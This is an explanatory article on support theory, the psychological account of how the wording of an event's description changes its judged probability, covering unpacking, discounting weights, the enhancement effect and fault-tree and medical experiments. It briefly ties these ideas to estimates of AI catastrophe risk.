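# Support theory: how the description of an event changes its judged probability, and what this means for AI catastrophe estimates

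## Events, descriptions and the problem support theory addresses

Support theory is a psychological theory of how people judge probabilities. Amos Tversky, a psychologist at Stanford University, and Derek Koehler, of the University of Waterloo, set it out in *Support Theory* (1994). Its central claim is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so rewording a description can change the judged probability even though the event stays the same.

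Judgments about causes of death show what the theory has to explain. One group of people put the probability that a death in the United States comes from a natural cause at 58%. Other people judged narrower causes one at a time, and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for "other natural causes". These three categories cover all natural deaths without overlapping, so their probabilities should add up to 58%, but they add up to 73%.

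Nobody in either group made an obvious mistake. Someone who has never looked at mortality tables could reasonably guess 58%, or 18% for cancer. A single probability judgment is also hard to mark right or wrong, because people who know different things may sensibly hold different probabilities for the same event. But a researcher can check whether several judgments are consistent, and these four are not, since no set of true death rates could make them all correct at once.

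Perhaps the people who judged the parts were gloomier about disease than the other group. An experiment in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) avoided this problem by having the same people judge all the parts. The 115 participants, Stanford students and staff, read about students at an imagined university who had definitely majored in one of its four social sciences: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Given one course that a student had taken, they judged the probability of each major. They were told that a 35% chance of one major means a 65% chance of some other. Each set of four answers should have totalled 100%, but only 7 participants had totals of 100% or less. The researchers had scattered the questions and changed the students' names from one question to the next, so that participants would not feel pressed to make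 the numbers add up. The finding therefore applies to judgments that people make one at a time, and they might still reach 100% if they saw all four majors together.

### Events and their descriptions

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. A description is a phrase that picks out that set, and most events have several. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives the example of a presidential election, where "the Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" may describe the same result. The set of outcomes a description picks out is its *extension*, and *extensionality* is the rule that descriptions with the same extension must get the same probability. Some writers call this rule "description invariance", as in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016), which models human judgment with mathematics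 from quantum physics.

Standard probability theory never has to argue for extensionality. It assigns numbers to sets, and a set remains the same set whatever anyone calls it, so the wording has nowhere to enter. The rules in a textbook such as *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) all have this form. One of them concerns an event B and a list of cases A₁ to Aₙ that do not overlap and leave nothing out:

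P(B) = P(B and A₁) + P(B and A₂) + … + P(B and Aₙ)

Suppose B is a death from natural causes, and the cases are cancer, heart attack and all other natural causes. The rule then requires 58 to equal 18 + 22 + 33, which is 73.

In the election example, a voter who does not know that the Democrat is the incumbent may reasonably give the two descriptions different probabilities, because as far as that voter knows, they describe different events. Different probabilities are much harder to justify in the causes of death example. "Other natural causes" covers every natural cause except cancer and heart attacks, so anyone who understands the words can work out that the full list covers the same deaths as "natural causes". The unpacking experiments mostly use descriptions like these, whose equivalence follows from the meaning of the words alone.

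Unpacking is easy to confuse with a more famous error, probably because both involve adding detail. Probability theory also requires that a part is never more probable than the whole that contains it, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the extension rule in a 1983 paper. Their best-known demonstration of people breaking this rule concerns Linda, a fictional woman whose character sketch makes her sound like a political activist. Many people judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Adding "and a feminist" picks out a smaller event, so the probability should not rise. Listing the causes of natural death, by contrast, leaves the event the same size. The death judgments also respect the extension rule, since none of the three parts was judged more probable than the 58% given to natural death as a whole.

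### Hypotheses, packed and unpacked

In support theory, a *hypothesis* is a description of an event, so two hypotheses can describe the same event. Every judgment weighs a *focal hypothesis*, whose probability the person has to state, against an *alternative hypothesis*. When someone judges whether John majors in economics, "economics" is the focal hypothesis.

The alternative is often a *residual hypothesis*, such as "not economics" or "the patient has something other than a cold", which covers specific possibilities without naming them. Brenner and Koehler give the example of the Best Picture Oscar. When five films are nominated, a person judging one film's chances is weighing it against the other four, but may never think of those four separately.

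A *packed* description names an event as a whole, for example "homicide". An *unpacked* description of the same event lists ways it could happen, for example "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". According to support theory, the two descriptions differ in *support*, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for a hypothesis A. The judged probability of the focal hypothesis, the one being judged, is its share of the total support. Support may rest on hard data, such as the homicide rate in a population, or on an impression, such as how closely Jim's personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student.

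Unpacking a hypothesis usually raises its support. Tversky and Koehler found that the focal hypothesis is judged more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. For example, people tend to think economics less likely when they read "political science, psychology or sociology" in place of "not economics".

Koehler and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A list may remind people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked, or it may draw more attention to possibilities that were previously left implicit. Someone who had forgotten that strangers commit homicides has a good reason to raise their estimate when reminded, but someone who had strangers in mind all along and now merely finds them more vivid does not.

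*Subadditivity* occurs when people judge the whole less probable than the sum of its separately judged parts. The causes of death are an example, with a gap of 15 percentage points. *Superadditivity* occurs when people judge the whole more probable than that sum. The judgments would have been superadditive if the first group had answered 80% for natural causes, because the parts totaled 73%.

The people who judged the parts had narrower causes named for them, and they also gave each cause its own number. The four death figures cannot show how much of the 15-point gap comes from each difference. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* distinguishes "implicit" unpacking, in which people answer a single question in either a packed or an unpacked wording, from "explicit" unpacking, in which the researcher compares the judgment of the whole with the sum of separate judgments of the parts.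 Implicit unpacking is the cleaner test of extensionality, because it involves one event and one answer, and only the wording varies. Brenner and Koehler describe support as rising, or at least not falling, both when the description is unpacked and when the parts are then judged separately. "Homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which in turn gets no more than the total for its two parts when people judge them separately.

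### Where the theory came from

By the early 1990s psychologists had extensive evidence that intuitive judgments break the rules of probability, in experts as well as laypeople. They usually explained the errors by heuristics, or mental shortcuts, such as availability, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had also reported in 1978 that more detail can raise a judged probability, based on work with fault trees, which are branching lists of the ways a system can fail. Tversky and Koehler wanted one formal model that would cover many such findings. The abstract of a 1994 National Science Foundation grant to Stanford for this research, listed on Grantome, presents the model as compatible with explanations by heuristics. They are compatible because a heuristic can supply the support, and the theory then describes how support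 becomes a probability.

Support theory also entered an older argument about whether probability theory is the right way to represent belief. Tversky and Koehler (2002), in *Support Theory*, a reprint of the 1994 paper as a book chapter, distinguish Bayesians, who represent degrees of belief by probabilities that add up in the standard way, from skeptics, who doubt that anyone can or should quantify uncertainty like this, and "revisionists", who quantify it using different rules. Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of belief functions is a revisionist model that allows a person with little evidence to give a low degree of belief both to a claim and to its denial, and to leave the rest uncommitted. Belief in a complete set of alternatives then totals 100% or less.

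People's actual totals err in the other direction, as the judgments about college majors did. Koehler and colleagues count this against Shafer's theory, and against a similar one by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, as accounts of how people judge. This hardly refutes either theory, because Shafer and Cohen were developing a logic of evidence, not a psychology. But the revisionist models, like the Bayesian one, attach belief to events rather than to descriptions of them, so none of them can explain an effect of wording.

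Judged probabilities sum to more than 100% when several possibilities are packed together in a remainder, as support theory predicts. Physicians and options traders show this excess too. Brenner and Koehler reject the less radical explanation that people overrate whatever hypothesis they are asked about, because that bias would also push the sum above 100% when there are only two specific hypotheses. When people judge one specific hypothesis against another, and then judge the same pair the other way round, the two answers typically sum to 100%, though Brenner and Koehler cite a few studies that found exceptions.

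These findings are more widely accepted than any one explanation of them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, published in 2023, proposes a different mechanism from support theory's but still requires a model to reproduce the same two patterns. Judged probabilities for two exhaustive options sum to 1 on average, and the sum becomes increasingly too high as the number of parts grows.

Tversky developed the theory in the last years of his life and died in 1996. A revision he wrote with Yuval Rottenstreich appeared in 1997. The original version assumed that a list judged as a whole gets as much support as its items get in total when judged separately. The revision allows the separate total to be higher. Both versions share a core claim, which Tversky and Koehler stated in a sentence quoted in *The importance of probability interference in social science* (2007): "the judged probability of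 an event depends on the explicitness of its description."

That sentence is about how people judge probability, not how they should, and Koehler and colleagues call the theory a "descriptive account". If 58% and 73% are judgments of the same event, at least one needs correcting. Support theory doesn't show which one, and it gives no general reason to trust the longer list.

### Judged probability and belief

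A *judged probability* is the number a person states when asked how likely an event is. The answer is *revealed* if it reports a belief the person already held, and *constructed* if the person forms it while answering. Economists use "revealed" differently, for probabilities they infer from a person's choices, such as which bets the person accepts. Peter Wakker uses the economists' meaning in *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013), where he describes support theory as dealing with direct judgments, not probabilities revealed through decisions.

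Koehler and colleagues lean toward the view that people construct a probability judgment when asked for one. They argue that people evidently do not reach the probability of a hypothesis by adding up assessments of its components, but instead "appear to construct and evaluate a summary or composite representation" of it. This does not show that people had no earlier belief, because a person could consult an old opinion while constructing the summary.

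The comparison of causes of death does not decide the matter either, because it did not measure what participants believed before they were asked. It does rule out that all four numbers accurately reflect a single settled, coherent set of beliefs shared by both groups. Some people may well have had a firm view about cancer but none about "natural causes", a category few people have reason to think about.

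The same uncertainty affects estimates of AI risk. Researchers ask people for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and writers publish detailed scenarios of how it could happen. If a reader states a higher probability after reading such a scenario, the details may have built up support at the moment of judgment, brought out a belief the reader already held, or given the reader new information.

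## How support is turned into a probability

Support theory consists of a formula that turns support into a probability and an inequality that describes how support changes as a description becomes more detailed. The formula applies when exactly one of two hypotheses is true. A is the focal hypothesis, B is the alternative, and P(A,B) is the judged probability of A rather than B:

P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

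Suppose a doctor is sure that a patient has either flu or a cold, and the symptoms give flu a support of 6 and a cold a support of 2. The formula gives flu a probability of 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. Supports of 60 and 20 would give the same answer, because only the ratio matters. Support therefore has no natural unit, and the figure for one hypothesis is meaningful only in comparison with the figure for another.

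Support can rest on memories and arguments as well as on statistics and stereotypes. Narens's *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space* quotes examples from the 1994 paper. Someone might assess the chance of an oil spill by how easily similar accidents come to mind, or doubt a defendant's guilt because a guilty person would not have reported the crime. The formula applies only after the person has somehow reduced all this to a single measure of strength.

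Researchers can also run the formula backwards. Dividing the judged probability of A by the judged probability of B gives the odds, and the odds equal the ratio of the two supports:

P(A,B) / P(B,A) = s(A) / s(B)

The doctor's 75% for flu and 25% for a cold are odds of 3 to 1, which is the ratio of their support values (for example, 6 and 2). Nobody can observe support directly, but the theory is testable because the doctor's odds must be consistent with each other. If they are 3 to 1 for flu over a cold and 2 to 1 for a cold over an allergy, they must be 6 to 1 for flu over an allergy, a probability of about 86%. If the doctor says 70% instead, no set of support values can produce all three answers.

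This prediction assumes that flu has the same support whichever illness it is compared with. Brenner and Koehler call this assumption context independence and cite several studies that confirmed it. But it is a strong assumption, and people judging a simulated bicycle race systematically violated it. When riders were similar in one respect, their other differences counted for more.

### Judgments between two hypotheses

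If the doctor judges flu against a cold, and later a cold against flu, the formula fixes the total:

P(A,B) + P(B,A) = (s(A) + s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

The doctor's two answers add up to 100% no matter how badly the doctor has read the symptoms, because an error in support raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other. *A theory of belief* (Narens, 2003) describes a test in which professional options traders judged the probability that Microsoft's share price would close within a certain range on a future date. The traders' probabilities added up to about 98% when two ranges covered all the possible prices, and to about 150% when four ranges covered them.

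The probabilities people give for a statement and its opposite don't always add up to 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked people extremely hard general knowledge questions, such as whether gasoline has a higher freezing point than alcohol, and the two probabilities typically added up to about 90%. People knew almost nothing in favor of the statement they were judging, and they may not have noticed that they knew just as little in favor of its opposite. When the researchers stated both possibilities before asking about one of them, the total was about 101%.

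Narens describes a repair by Brenner and Rottenstreich, who let a hypothesis have one support value when it is focal and a different one when it is the alternative. With this change, the formula no longer fixes the total for a pair, so the theory loses one of its clearest predictions. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, proposed another extension after finding totals above and below 100%.

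Even probabilities that total exactly 100% may be a poor measure of how certain people feel. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argued that asking for a number reminds people that they have 100 points to divide, which makes them look at the evidence for both sides. He gave 440 students short scenarios, including one about two candidates for a political award. In one version both candidates looked strong, and in the other both looked weak. Some students answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, while others picked one of 11 phrases from "impossible" to "certain". Windschitl scored both scales from 0 to 10 and added each student's answers for the two candidates.

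The average total rose from 9.9 for the weak pair to 10.5 for the strong pair on the numeric scale, and from 10.3 to 12.4 on the verbal scale. A verbal total above 10 is not an error in itself, because the phrases do not convert neatly into probabilities. But the much larger rise on the verbal scale suggests that people can be fairly confident in each of two rivals until they are asked for percentages. In a second experiment, students who had first given numeric probabilities also made different choices afterwards, closer to what a fixed 100 points would require. This suggests that stating a probability does more than report a certainty the person already had.

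### How detail adds support

The inequality compares three ways of getting at the same event. H is a packed description, and H1 and H2 are parts that do not overlap and together make up the whole of H:

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

The first gain comes from listing the parts, and the second from judging them separately. Either can be zero.

In an invented example, a death was either an accident or a homicide. "Accident" has a support of 6, "homicide" has a support of 3, and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has a support of 4. The judged probability of homicide is then 3/9, or 33%, when the question says "homicide", and 4/10, or 40%, when it lists the two kinds. Replacing "homicide" with the list also lowers the judged probability of an accident from 6/9, or 67%, to 6/10, or 60%.

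The formula thus predicts both of the unpacking effects that Tversky and Koehler found, and it does so for any numbers, as dividing its top and bottom by s(A) makes clear:

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + s(B)/s(A))

Anything that adds to s(A) makes the fraction s(B)/s(A) smaller and the probability larger. Anything that adds to s(B) does the opposite.

The second gain appears only in the 1997 revision. If "homicide by an acquaintance" has a support of 2.5 on its own and "homicide by a stranger" has 2, the 1994 version gives the list of both their sum, 4.5. Rottenstreich and Tversky revised it after finding lists that got less support than their items got in total when judged separately. They suggested two reasons for this.

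One is repacking. A person who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may just think "homicide" and judge that. If the repacking is complete, the list gets a support of 3, the same as the packed description, so unpacking the wording has no effect. The supports from the separate questions still add up to 4.5, because a question about strangers alone gives the person nothing to repack.

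The other is anchoring, in which a person starts from one figure and adjusts it too little. Here a person might first assess homicide by an acquaintance at 2.5, then move upward to allow for strangers, but stop at 4. Either process, or both, could explain why a list gets 4 when its items total 4.5. Narens reports much stronger evidence for a gain from separate questions than for a gain from listing alone, as one would expect if people often repack.

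The inequality applies only when one description lists the parts of the other. When someone rolls two dice, "the sum is 3" and "the product is 2" describe the same result, a 1 and a 2, but neither description lists the other's parts. Support theory allows people to give them different probabilities, but it does not predict which will be higher.

### When a support function exists

Since nobody can observe support, Tversky and Koehler had to show when it makes sense to speak of it at all. They proved that support values satisfying the formula and the 1994 inequality exist if people's judgments meet four conditions, and only then. As Narens restates them, the conditions amount to this:

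- The two judgments of a pair add up to 100%.
- Adding a third possibility does not disturb the odds between the first two. If flu is three times as probable as a cold when the doctor compares just those two, then flu rather than "a cold or an allergy" is three times as probable as a cold rather than "flu or an allergy".
- Odds multiply consistently. The odds of A over B times the odds of C over D equal the odds of A over D times the odds of C over B.
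- Replacing a packed description with a list never lowers its probability, and the probability of the list equals the sum for its items when people judge each item against everything else.

The theorem is useful in practice because each condition involves only judged probabilities, which researchers can collect. If any condition fails, no choice of support values will make the 1994 model fit those judgments.

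The 1997 revision drops the condition about a third possibility, because it holds only if the support for a list such as "a cold or an allergy" equals the sum of the support for its items. It also replaces the last condition with a weaker one about odds. Against the same alternative, the odds for the packed description are no higher than the odds for the list, which are no higher than the sum of the odds for the separate items. In the homicide example, these figures are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75.

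The person must also recognize that the list covers the same event as the packed description, a requirement that Tversky and Koehler took for granted and the 1997 paper states openly. Tversky and Koehler assumed "recognition of exclusivity, but not perfect recall", so a person may know that the biological and physical sciences do not overlap without being able to name every discipline in either. But someone who learns from the list that the category includes something they would have excluded is in the same position as the voter who did not know that the Democrat was the incumbent. If that person gives the list a higher probability, their judgment is not evidence for the inequality.

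### The discount on everything else

When people judge whether a student majors in economics (A), the residual "not economics" packs together political science (B), psychology (C) and sociology (D). Koehler and colleagues measure how much support the three other majors lose by being packed into it:

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

The discounting weight w lies between 0 and 1. When w is 1, the residual's support equals the total support its members would get if judged separately, and when w is 0.5, it is half that total.

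The total for the four majors exceeds 100% whenever the weight w is below 1. If w were 1, each answer would be that major's share of all the support, so the four would add up to 100%. A lower weight shrinks the denominator in each answer, which raises all four. When n hypotheses have equal support, the total is n / (1 + (n − 1) × w). With a weight of 0.8, the total is 118% for four hypotheses and 122% for ten, and it stays below 125% however many there are.

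A constant weight has a consequence that turned out to be wrong. If the evidence for all four majors doubles, the support for the residual doubles too, and no probability changes. Koehler and colleagues proposed instead that the weight falls as the focal hypothesis gains support:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive number that researchers estimate from the data. The idea is that the stronger the evidence for psychology, the less likely people are to break "not psychology" into economics, political science and sociology and consider the evidence for each.

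If four hypotheses each have a support of 0.4 and b is 0.5, the weight is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. For any one hypothesis, the other three have a total support of 1.2, which the weight reduces to 0.96 when they are grouped as the residual. Each hypothesis then has a judged probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or about 29%, and the four probabilities add up to 118%.

If the support for each hypothesis doubles to 0.8, the weight drops to 0.6, and the residual keeps 1.44 of the other hypotheses' combined support of 2.4. Each hypothesis then gets 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.44), or about 36%, for a total of 143%. The evidence still favors no hypothesis over the others, but each is judged more probable than before. With a constant weight of 0.8, each would have stayed at 29%.

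This is consistent with the earlier point that support has no natural unit, because changing the unit also changes b, and the two changes cancel out. Stronger evidence leaves b unchanged, so the probabilities change. The straight line does have a limit, though, since in this example a support above 2 would make the weight negative, which has no meaning.

### Evidence that favors every hypothesis at once

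Koehler and colleagues call this rise in the total the *enhancement effect*. Under probability theory, evidence cannot make all of the possibilities more probable, because whatever one gains the others must lose. But evidence can increase the support for all of them at once. For example, taking a statistics course fits a student of any of the four social sciences.

In an experiment with college majors, 115 participants judged each major in light of four courses. A separate group of 46 Stanford students rated how closely each course was related to each major, from 0 to 10.

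| Course the student had taken | Average relatedness to the four majors | Total of the four probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
| French literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 142% |

The total should have been 100% for every course, but it rose with the course's relevance. If the four majors had equal support, a total of 142% would correspond to a discounting weight of about 0.61, and the 218% total for statistics would correspond to a weight of about 0.28. At a weight of 0.28, the majors grouped into the residual lose nearly three quarters of their support.

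Participants who were asked how likely a statistics student is to major in economics might instead have estimated what share of economics majors take statistics. Those shares do not have to add up to 100%, since every economics major and every psychology major might take the course. To check for this confusion, Koehler and colleagues asked 35 other students to estimate the shares. The estimates for statistics and Western civilization were higher than the original probabilities for all four majors, and those for French literature and physics were lower. If the original participants had confused the two questions, the two sets of answers would have been similar. The researchers allow that some participants may have confused them, but this could not have produced the whole effect.

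Asking about groups instead of individuals reduced subadditivity but didn't eliminate it. Among 170 Stanford undergraduates, some judged the probability that a particular student had a given major, and others estimated the proportion of social science students in the course who had it. Across majors, the probabilities totaled 187% for the statistics course and 157% for the French literature course, while the proportions totaled 161% and 111%. This fits the earlier finding in *Support Theory* that subadditivity is weaker in judgments of frequency. The enhancement effect persisted, and the gap between the courses was, if anything, wider.

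In a further experiment, the researchers added evidence about a student instead of replacing one course with another. The 182 undergraduates first read a single fact. In one version, they read that Greg had taken a philosophy course on logic, and the probabilities they gave for his possible majors totaled 148%. They then learned that he had also studied comparative government, worked with disabled children and at an investment bank, and took an interest in class differences. Each new detail pointed to a different major, and the total rose to 188%. The total also rose when the new details fitted all the majors equally well. After participants read that Lisa had taken statistics and Western civilization and subscribed to *Time* magazine, her total rose from 138% to 163%.

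People evidently base support on how well a description suits a major, and a longer description can suit it better. If support were simply the probability that an economics student would fit Greg's description, it would have fallen with each added detail, because every detail excludes some students. The same is true of the other majors.

A smaller group of 31 participants judged each major against a full list, such as "Economics rather than Political Science, Psychology, or Sociology". Their totals were lower but still ranged from 127% to 159%, and also rose with added evidence. Under the 1994 version of the theory, a list gets all the support of its items, so these totals should have been exactly 100%. The results are a good reason to prefer the 1997 revision, and they mean that naming the alternatives does not by itself end the discounting.

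The effect also appears in judgments about criminal cases. The 115 participants in the first experiment also read about an embezzlement and a murder adapted from a P. D. James novel. Each case had four suspects, exactly one of them guilty. Sixty participants judged the probability of guilt for two of the suspects, first after a short introduction and again after learning more about everyone's motives. The total for the four suspects rose from 167% to 194% in the embezzlement case and from 143% to 181% in the murder case. The judged probability of guilt fell for only one suspect, an artist who had an alibi according to the new information.

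An earlier study by Robinson and Hastie found much larger totals, even though each participant judged every suspect, which ought to have made the excess easy to notice. The totals were about 150% with no incriminating clues, 250% with two and 430% with four. When a clue pointed to one suspect, people raised that suspect's probability and left the others unchanged.

More information does not always have this effect. Peterson and Pitz gave people one, two or three of a baseball team's statistics and asked how many games the team would win. The totals rose from 126% to 161% and then 186%, but only when the statistics conflicted, such as strong batting with weak pitching. Koehler found something similar with invented strains of flu. After 240 practice cases, people gave totals averaging 128% for patients whose symptoms suggested two or more strains, and 107% for the rest. So the amount of evidence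 matters less than how many hypotheses it supports.

Koehler and colleagues tentatively attribute this to people combining the alternatives into a single composite before judging how well the evidence fits. Suppose someone with a key burgled a store, and all four suspects are employees with keys. When a detective considers one suspect, the key should support the other three together three times as strongly as it supports that suspect. But a detective who thinks of the other three only as "some other employee" may give the key equal weight on both sides. If nothing else separates the suspects, the detective will judge each one 50% likely to be guilty, and the four probabilities will add up to 200%.

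Raters of academic fields may also have judged a whole category by the member that fitted best. They gave French literature a relatedness of 3.36 to the social sciences as a whole, close to its rating for sociology, 3.50, and well above its average of 2.8.

### Measuring support independently

If researchers infer support only from the probabilities people state, using it to explain those probabilities is circular. Koehler and colleagues therefore had different people rate the strength of the evidence directly. For the majors, these people rated how related two academic fields are, and for the crimes, they rated how suspicious each suspect seemed. For Greg and Lisa, they answered a more general question about how much a description "supported" the conclusion that the student had a certain major.

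They then put the ratings into the formula in place of support and estimated b. In the first experiment with majors, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average probabilities, compared with 0.62 for a model with a constant weight. The typical error fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 percentage points, and some predictions were far off. Applied to the published averages, the model gives an 87% chance that a statistics student majors in economics, while participants gave 66%. In the crime experiment, the linear model had a better correlation than the constant-weight model but a larger typical error, and the estimate of b was not reliably different from zero. The evidence for the enhancement effect is strong, but the evidence that the effect is linear is much weaker.

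Koehler and colleagues object that raters asked the general question about support may not distinguish support from probability. Someone asked how strongly the evidence supports a particular major may just answer how likely that major is. In that case the model predicts one set of probabilities from another, so its success is unsurprising. Questions tailored to the subject are less open to this objection, but they depend on the assumption that people base their probabilities on relatedness or suspiciousness.

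The crime ratings may not measure support separately from judged probability. Before the extra information, the accountant in the embezzlement case had an average suspiciousness of 41 out of 100 and an average probability of guilt of 40%. For all four suspects together, the suspiciousness ratings added up to 170 and the probabilities to 167%. These averages fit two explanations: suspiciousness may be exactly what people consult when they judge guilt, or people may have taken "suspicious" to mean "probably guilty". The relatedness ratings are more convincing. The people who gave them compared pairs of academic fields, and the instructions called both members of a pair "academic fields" so that nobody would try to work out a student's chances.

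*An evidential support accumulation model of subjective probability* (Grondin, Koehler and White, 2003) presents a version of the theory that derives the value of each piece of evidence from frequencies in the judge's own experience rather than from ratings. Brenner and Koehler, who also did without ratings, asked 186 students at the University of Waterloo about the five films nominated for the 1998 Best Picture Oscar. One group divided 100% among all five films, and the researchers used these shares as the films' support. Each of the other groups began by judging a single film.

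People who divided the points gave *Titanic* 56%, while those who judged it alone gave it 77%. The odds against *Titanic* were therefore 0.79 when people considered each of the other four films, but 0.30 when those films were packed together. Dividing 0.30 by 0.79 gives a discounting weight of 0.38. *The Full Monty*, which few people expected to win, got 7.1% when people divided the points and 8.4% when they judged it alone, which gives a weight of 0.83. The stronger film's rivals were discounted more heavily, as the linear model requires. These weights can be calculated without asking raters to say what "support" means.

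The method assumes that people who divide 100 points among five films give each film its full support. Brenner and Koehler also checked film by film whether each one counted for less in the residual when the focal film was stronger, and it did in 27 of 30 comparisons. But when they had people estimate the popularity of college majors, a question about frequencies, the same pattern appeared in only 42% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

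## Experiments on listing the ways an event could happen

Sixteen years before support theory, researchers used fault trees to measure how much lower people judge the probability of a residual hypothesis when its contents are left unnamed. A fault tree branches from a failure into its possible causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate how likely a system is to fail, and a missing branch can make the estimate badly wrong. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart.

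In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give Browns Ferry as an example of how experts overlook routes to disaster. They also describe an experiment they published in 1978, which tested whether people notice missing branches.

### Missing branches

The experiment used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. In one group, 93 college students saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups saw only three of the named branches. The researchers left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 29 students, and the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems for another 26. Every group read in the instructions that the named branches "probably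 don't cover all possibilities".

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14. They had added only about a sixth of the missing 39 to that category and spread the rest over the other branches they were shown.

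These students answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. Removing the three branches from the full tree and scaling up the rest to total 100 gives 43.2 for the battery and 12.8 for "all other problems". The students' averages were 43.2 and 14.0. The group without the battery, fuel and engine branches did somewhat better, moving 28% of the missing failures to "all other problems".

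The researchers then gave the task to professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems too harsh, because students moved only 16% on the same tree. With so few mechanics, though, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

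The researchers found the same result in a second study, where they also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a pruned tree thought this less likely than people who saw the full tree, even though the question described the event in the same way to everyone. So the missing branches lowered the judged probability of the failure itself, as well as changing how people divided up the failures.

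### A short list of diagnoses

Doctors make a similar judgment when they weigh a few likely diagnoses against everything else a patient might have. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old actress. She had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours, and her last period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

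"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the long list's three added diagnoses and its "none of the above" combined. The doctors gave these conditions 50% when none were named and a total of 69% when three were. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. The doctors knew that their answers had to total 100%, and the answers did, so adding them up would not reveal this error.

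The figures for cars and for the actress also give a discounting weight, which is the share of support that a residual category keeps when its members are not listed separately. On the full car tree, the combined odds of the starting system, the ignition system, mischief and "all other problems" against the other three branches were 46.8 to 53.3, or 0.88. On the pruned tree, the odds of "all other problems" against the same three branches were 14.0 to 85.7, or 0.16. Dividing the second ratio by the first, using unrounded values, gives a weight of 0.19.

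| Who judged | Possibilities left unnamed | Residual when they were unnamed | Total when they had names | Discounting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 0.19 |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 0.19 |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 0.35 |
| Hospital doctors | Appendicitis, kidney infection, pelvic inflammatory disease | 50% | 69% | 0.45 |

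The students' weight is the same for both trees, even though the missing branches were completely different. The mechanics' weight is nearly twice as high, so knowing about cars seems to have helped. The doctors' weight is higher still, but they judged a different problem with a different list, so this is weak evidence about whether doctors are better than mechanics at remembering what a list leaves out.

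### Whether people take the list as a hint

Participants in these experiments may have been making inferences about the questioner rather than neglecting the possibilities left off the list. The car instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies", and a student who saw three major deficiencies might reasonably conclude that any others were minor. A doctor might likewise assume that whoever wrote the question had listed the most likely diagnoses. Even a question about a single possibility could suggest that it is worth considering.

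In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler tested this for single questions. They asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the person's own telephone number. Someone whose number ended in 3 estimated the percentage with three children, and had little reason to think the researchers had picked 3 because it was common. The estimates for the different digits still totaled more than 100%.

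This shows that a hint cannot be the whole explanation when people judge possibilities one at a time. It is weaker evidence about lists, because nobody in the telephone experiment read one, and readers may be right to draw conclusions from what an author chooses to list. Mechanics presumably rely less than students on a psychologist's diagram to learn about cars, and they did move more of the missing failures to "all other problems". But they still moved less than half, which a hint alone does not easily explain.

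Redelmeier and colleagues also replied to the objection by arguing that a hint from the question should raise the judged probabilities of both an event and its opposite, so that they total more than 100%. They described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 149 medical students at the University of Toronto. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%.

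However, this may not settle the matter of hints. A question about the farmer has to name either survival or death, the two obvious outcomes, so naming one suggests very little. Naming one possibility out of four could suggest more.

### Forgotten possibilities and neglected ones

The clearest evidence on why unpacking works comes from judgments about the same farmer. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University each judged the probability of one of four outcomes for the farmer, knowing that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

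| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |

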